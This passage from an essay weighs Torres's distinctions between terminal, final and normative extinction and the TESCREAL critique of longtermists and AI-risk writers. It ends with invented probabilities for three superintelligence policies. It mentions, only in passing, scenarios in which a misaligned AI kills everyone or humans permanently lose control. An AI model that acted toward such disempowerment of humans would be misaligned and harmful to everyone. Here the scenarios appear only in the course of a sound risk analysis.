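AI Impacts could solve this by adding a question. After asking for the probability that no member of Homo sapiens remains, it could ask how likely it is, in that case, that conscious beings descended from or created by humans are still alive. Multiplying the two answers would give the probability of terminal extinction with a conscious successor, and subtracting that product from the first answer would give the probability of terminal extinction without one. For example, someone who answered 10% and 30% would be assigning a 3% probability to terminal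 extinction with a conscious successor and 7% to terminal extinction without one.

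## Whether the taxonomy clarifies or confuses the debate about AI risk

Two people can agree that "human extinction should be avoided" and still want incompatible futures. In an example from Torres, one person uses "human" to mean Homo sapiens and wants to preserve our species. The other also counts any descendants with certain properties as human, and is working to create a posthuman species that will supplant ours, which the first person would find repugnant. Torres concludes that "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless until the speaker explains what "human extinction" covers and whether Going Extinct, Being Extinct or both would be bad.

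"Meaningless" is too strong. A listener can be fairly sure that the speaker doesn't want an AI to kill everyone, which is what most warnings about AI are about. But the listener can't tell what the speaker would want if the AI worked as its makers intended, and Torres's complaint is mostly about that case.

### Torres's charge

In *Salon*, Torres claims that many of the people who popularised the idea of AI killing everyone care about final and normative extinction but not, ultimately, about terminal extinction. They expect advanced AI to bring a utopia in space with trillions of happy digital people, and they fear AI because a mistake could prevent this. If a misaligned AI killed us all next year, Torres writes, the great tragedy in their view would be that nobody was left to build the utopia. Torres doesn't think that everyone who signed the 2023 statement on extinction believes this, but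 says that at least 90% of the funding for the Center for AI Safety, which released the statement, comes from the community that does.

Later versions of the charge go further. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, an October 2025 Truthdig article on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Torres wrote that the two "don't actually care about whether our species goes extinct" and don't oppose building superintelligence, despite their pleas to stop the race towards it. A month later, in *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, Torres (2025) made a similar charge against technology investors and executives, including Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. That title, which an editor may have chosen, refers to humans rather than the species, and not caring about humans is a different and much more serious accusation.

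### The TESCREAL label

Torres calls the accused "TESCREALists". *TESCREAL*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, lists the seven parts of the acronym as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an early transhumanist movement. Singularitarians expect progress to accelerate abruptly once machines surpass human intelligence, and modern cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through space. The rationalists are a mostly online community that Yudkowsky helped found and whose members try to reason better.

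Gebru and Torres coined the term in 2023. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they did so while Torres was curating a series on eugenics for the site. Their paper on it appeared in *First Monday* in 2024 and, as its title suggests, connects the pursuit of human-level AI with both eugenics and the promise of utopia.

In *Salon*, Torres counts anyone who accepts more than one of the seven ideologies as a TESCREAList. This criterion is broad enough to include an effective altruist who gives to malaria charities and belongs to the rationalist community, even though neither commitment implies any view about posthumans. Torres presents the claim that virtually all TESCREALists expect us to become digital as a guess, and supports it mostly with quotations from a few prominent people.

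Members of these movements object to being grouped together. In Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism*, the futurist David Wood calls TESCREAL a "lazy concept" and compares it to the stereotype that all Scots are mean with money because some are. He was responding to an interview with Torres in the same magazine. In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) calls the grouping a fallacy of composition, the assumption that what is true of individual members is true of the whole. He also complains that Torres's article on superintelligence relies on just two texts by Bostrom to represent transhumanists.

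The complaint about composition is fair to the *Salon* article, which describes what "the TESCREAL ideologies" care about as if it were the same for all of them. It is less fair to the article Vilaça was answering, where Torres suggests only that one might classify "versions of" these ideologies as pro-extinctionist. The movements do share members, funders and ideas, so a historian might reasonably want a name for the overlap. But we can't infer from a shared history what any particular member thinks about the end of Homo sapiens.

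### What the accused have written

Three attitudes are easy to confuse: accepting some possible successors to humanity, not minding whether Homo sapiens lasts, and being indifferent to human deaths. Someone who holds either of the first two can still be horrified by the killing of humans.

There is plenty of evidence that many of the accused would accept some successors. Greaves and MacAskill define "human" to include them, and Ord includes new kinds of moral agents. In a passage that Torres quotes, Bostrom says transhumanists see human nature as "a work-in-progress" and hope that "we shall eventually manage to become posthuman". The word "we" is important because a person could become posthuman without dying. Torres also says that many TESCREALists hope to upload their minds and become immortal, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed up in 2018 to have his brain preserved.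 People who want to live forever are not indifferent to death, although they may care mostly about their own.

There is also fairly good evidence that some longtermists don't think the species itself matters much. Greaves argues for a broad reading of "humanity" partly to avoid a "fetishization of species boundaries". She says this openly in a paper about definitions, so it is not the secret that the *Salon* article describes. Anyone who thinks moral status depends on what a being is like, rather than on its ancestry, is likely to agree.

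The evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares are indifferent to human deaths is much weaker, and some of their writing contradicts it. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls wiping out humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right". The page endorses building minds that surpass humanity one day, so Torres is right that they don't oppose superintelligence forever, but it compares killing everyone who stands in the way to the behaviour of a supervillain. That objection is hard to reconcile with indifference to the people who would die, though it doesn't show that Yudkowsky and Soares would mind a peaceful end to the species. Yudkowsky has said he would accept trading humanity for the right kind of superintelligence if there were no other way to get it.

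Torres quotes a similar statement by Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage, who call the painful deaths of billions of people "one very bad thing about human extinction", then say the absence of future generations would be far worse. Greaves likewise says the immediate harm in an existential catastrophe is "also large by any normal standards". In *The Precipice*, Ord includes the harm to people alive at the time among several reasons to avoid an existential catastrophe.

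Some of the evidence favours Torres. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that disasters such as the world wars were tragic for the people affected, but from the perspective of humankind as a whole were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". According to Torres, Beckstead argued that, other things being equal, we should prioritise saving lives in rich countries over poor ones, because people in rich countries are better placed to protect the long-term future. Neither writer says that deaths don't matter. But if the future matters vastly more, a theory that counts deaths as bad could still justify a great many of them for a slightly better chance of a good future.

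Other evidence barely supports the charge. In *Salon*, Torres cites a passage in which MacAskill suggests that human expansion may have been good for wild animals, if their lives are worse than nothing on average. This is a reason to welcome more humans, though it may alarm conservationists. Torres begins the article on digital eugenics with an interview in which Thiel hesitated when asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, and then said "Well, I don't know". He may have been indifferent, or he may have been wondering whether posthumans would count as part of the human race, which by Torres's own argument a careful speaker ought to ask.

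The charge fits people like Moravec and Shiller best, because they argue for replacement or celebrate it. Even Shiller's argument doesn't justify forcing replacement on anyone.

The fullest direct reply to Torres comes from Vilaça, who defends a paper he wrote with Andrea Lavazza that Torres had criticised as "digital eugenics". Lavazza was also one of the two reviewers of the article in which Torres made that criticism. Vilaça says the paper asks whether, if human extinction were imminent and irreversible, it would be better to create silicon successors that preserve some of what is valuable about us than to do nothing. He says it doesn't advocate extinction or call for doing away with biology. He also objects that calling a view eugenic discredits it before anyone has examined it.

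Torres's terms help Vilaça's argument. In his scenario, nobody can prevent terminal extinction, so the only remaining choice is whether it will also be final. A person who values Homo sapiens above everything could still want to leave a successor, just as a person without children might want to leave their house to someone who would look after it.

### Objections to the taxonomy

Terminal extinction, final extinction and existential catastrophe make an odd set, because only the last term includes a value judgment. Torres doesn't list existential catastrophe as a type of extinction, but does list normative extinction, which has the same problem.

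The best defence of the taxonomy is that the extinction terms describe who survives, while "existential catastrophe" describes how much of the future's value is lost. A government might want to know both when assessing a policy. The taxonomy is useful as long as nobody treats the categories as mutually exclusive or adds up their probabilities.

Defining existential catastrophe by a descriptive condition, such as a permanent fall in population, would only hide the judgment of value. As Greaves points out, anyone choosing the condition has to rely on their own beliefs about which cases matter.

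The wide sense of "successor" is a worse problem, because under it a misaligned AI that kills everyone and keeps running has not caused final extinction. Torres can reply that this case is a normative extinction, and that such cases are why the list needs a third type. But then the distinction between terminal and final extinction adds very little to the AI debate, because nearly all the disagreement is about what the successor is like, which the word "final" doesn't describe.

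The definition of "final extinction" could be stricter and count only conscious beings as humanity's successors, but nobody knows how to check whether a machine is conscious. If successors must also have good lives, "final extinction" becomes evaluative too. Requiring only consciousness seems the better choice for most discussions of AI, because it excludes an unfeeling AI, as expected, and still allows people to disagree about which lives are worth having. Anyone who uses another test should say so.

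The terms are also easy to confuse, because "terminal" and "final" mean almost the same thing in ordinary English and neither suggests which one involves successors. Even Torres, in a comment at Daily Nous, used "terminal" where the *Salon* article has "final". "Extinction with successors" and "extinction without successors" would be longer but much harder to mix up.

Some critics may think the distinctions don't matter, because all sides already oppose the most discussed scenario. Torres concludes the article on superintelligence by pointing to this agreement, a conclusion that Vilaça says "doesn't sound so innovative". Vilaça and Nicholas Agar have also argued that superintelligence is a "charismatic" threat, which may take too much of our limited capacity for worry away from threats with better evidence.

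Torres could answer that people who agree about what to prevent can still disagree about what should come afterwards. If engineers learned to make AI do what its makers want, one group might consider the danger over, while another might think the most dangerous period had just begun, because the makers could now replace us on purpose. Even before then, the groups could disagree about how much to sacrifice to avoid a small chance of extinction. This reply seems right, but it limits what the taxonomy can add to debates about whether a misaligned AI is likely or how to prevent one.

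### Three policies, ranked

Suppose a world government must choose one of three policies for superintelligence. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

- Lasting ban: nobody ever builds superintelligence. There is a 2% chance that some other disaster kills everyone and leaves no successor. Otherwise, people live well on Earth for as long as it remains habitable, but achieve only a tiny fraction of what technology would allow.
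- Cautious development: AI helps to prevent other disasters, so the chance that one of them kills everyone is only 1%. There is a 9% chance that an unconscious AI kills everyone and carries on without us. Otherwise, humans flourish alongside AI and achieve most of what technology allows.
- Planned replacement: everyone willingly stops having children, and machines take over. There is a 1% chance that a disaster kills everyone before the machines are ready, and a 19% chance that the machines turn out not to be conscious. Otherwise, they have lives as good as ours would have been and achieve just as much.

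The table shows how likely each policy is to end badly by each of six criteria. Many people care most about the last criterion, though it isn't one of the three categories. The two existential catastrophe rows assume that flourishing successors are as valuable as flourishing humans.

| Bad outcome | Lasting ban | Cautious development | Planned replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal extinction | 2% | 10% | 100% |
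| Final extinction, if any successor counts | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Final extinction, if only conscious successors count | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Existential catastrophe, if living well on Earth is good enough | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Existential catastrophe, if we must achieve most of what technology allows | 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Everyone alive dies early | 2% | 10% | 1% |

The ban is the safest policy for someone who wants to preserve Homo sapiens, unless people can reduce the risk from AI from 9% to below 1%. The ban is the worst policy on the loose test for successors, because human extinction caused by AI doesn't count as final extinction on that test, but hardly anyone would choose a policy on that basis.

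The ban counts as an existential catastrophe in one of the two rows for that term but not in the other, although the facts are the same in both. The 100% figure depends on the assumption that we can't achieve most of what technology allows without superintelligence. Torres attributes roughly this belief to TESCREALists. Someone who thought people could achieve this more slowly by other means would not consider the ban a catastrophe.

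The belief can have extreme consequences when combined with a very ambitious view of the future. If a good life confined to Earth is worth only 1% of the ambitious future, the ban has an expected value of 0.98 on a scale of 0 to 100. Cautious development would have an expected value of 5 even if it had a 95% chance of killing everyone, so a person who simply maximised expected value would choose to develop superintelligence. This is probably the strongest reason to ask people who warn about AI what they mean by a catastrophe.

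Planned replacement is the safest policy by the last criterion, because it ends the species while killing almost no one. An equivalence theorist who accepted the numbers would have to rank it first, which Torres would presumably dislike. This ranking depends heavily on everyone being willing. If the government had to force people to stop having children, an equivalence theorist could object to the suffering this caused.

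Most of the conflict over the ban disappears if it is temporary. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* (Arepo, 2022), a post on the EA Forum, uses a calculation by Bostrom to argue that even a delay of 10 million years would matter little compared with premature extinction. So if a century-long ban allowed people to reduce the 9% risk to 1%, both a longtermist with the most ambitious view of the future and someone who wants to preserve Homo sapiens should support it. Both could also sign the October 2025 statement, which asks for a ban only until certain conditions are met, though they would later disagree about whether to lift the ban.

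Some people who favor replacing humanity would object even to a delay. Torres quotes a report that Larry Page worried "AI paranoia would delay the digital utopia". The categories are therefore more useful for identifying who would oppose any ban, or want to end one, than for distinguishing among the people who currently want one.

### Other ways of speaking

Arepo criticises the older vocabulary from inside longtermism. Like other critics, Arepo complains that an "existential catastrophe" need not threaten anyone's existence or look like a disaster at the time. People might live happily on Earth until the sun died and still count as having suffered one because they never spread through space. Arepo notes that it could even be an existential catastrophe if everyone adopted an ethical theory that didn't value larger populations. Arepo favours theories that do value them, but thinks the terminology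 shouldn't settle the question in advance.

Arepo suggests that terms should have clear formal relationships, create categories only where there are real divisions, stay close to ordinary language and avoid suggesting anything unintended. Torres's terms have a clear formal relationship, because every final extinction is also a terminal one. Terminal extinction is also a fairly sharp category, apart from slow evolution and the other borderline cases. However, the terms are far from ordinary language.

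Arepo's alternative has a bias similar to the one it is meant to remove. Arepo wants to ask how likely civilisation is to reach the stars, rather than whether it would "recover" from a disaster, which could mean anything from rebuilding industry to restarting a space programme. The new question is more precise, but it is the right one only for people who think reaching the stars is what matters.

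One commenter on the post raised a different problem, that phrases such as "future people" lead readers to think only about humans even when the writer means all sentient beings. The commenter compared this to using "mankind" for women as well as men. A second commenter replied by quoting Ord, who says that his focus on humanity isn't meant to exclude animals or successors to Homo sapiens. The second commenter later agreed that "humanity's potential" could mislead, because readers might take it to mean the value humans could experience rather than the value they could create. These misunderstandings are much like those that worry Torres, but the first commenter wanted more attention to non-human minds, whereas Torres wants readers who value Homo sapiens to be suspicious of them.

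In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp propose studying the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having. This would suit the policy example quite well. One group could estimate the 9% chance that AI kills everyone, and another could debate whether a good life on Earth is enough. The groups would still have to talk to each other, since nobody can study the causes of human extinction without first deciding whether a world of uploads would count as extinction.

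Yudkowsky and Soares avoid technical terms in their title by saying that "everyone dies". This is the clearest warning of a massacre, and it makes clear to people that they and their children are at risk. But it doesn't cover disempowerment or every case in which humans disappear. In the novella *Friendship Is Optimal*, which *varieties of doom* discusses, a superintelligence uploads people into a world of ponies. Whether everyone has died in that story depends on whether a person can survive being uploaded.

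It would help if surveys and forecasts reported extinction and disempowerment separately. A researcher could give a 6% chance that AI leads to the disappearance of Homo sapiens and a 4% chance that humans survive but permanently lose control to AI. These outcomes can't both be true at the same date, so a reader could add them to get 10% and see how much of the total involved extinction. The researcher would still need to mention any successors she expected and add a third figure for a permanent dictatorship run by humans, which belongs to neither group.
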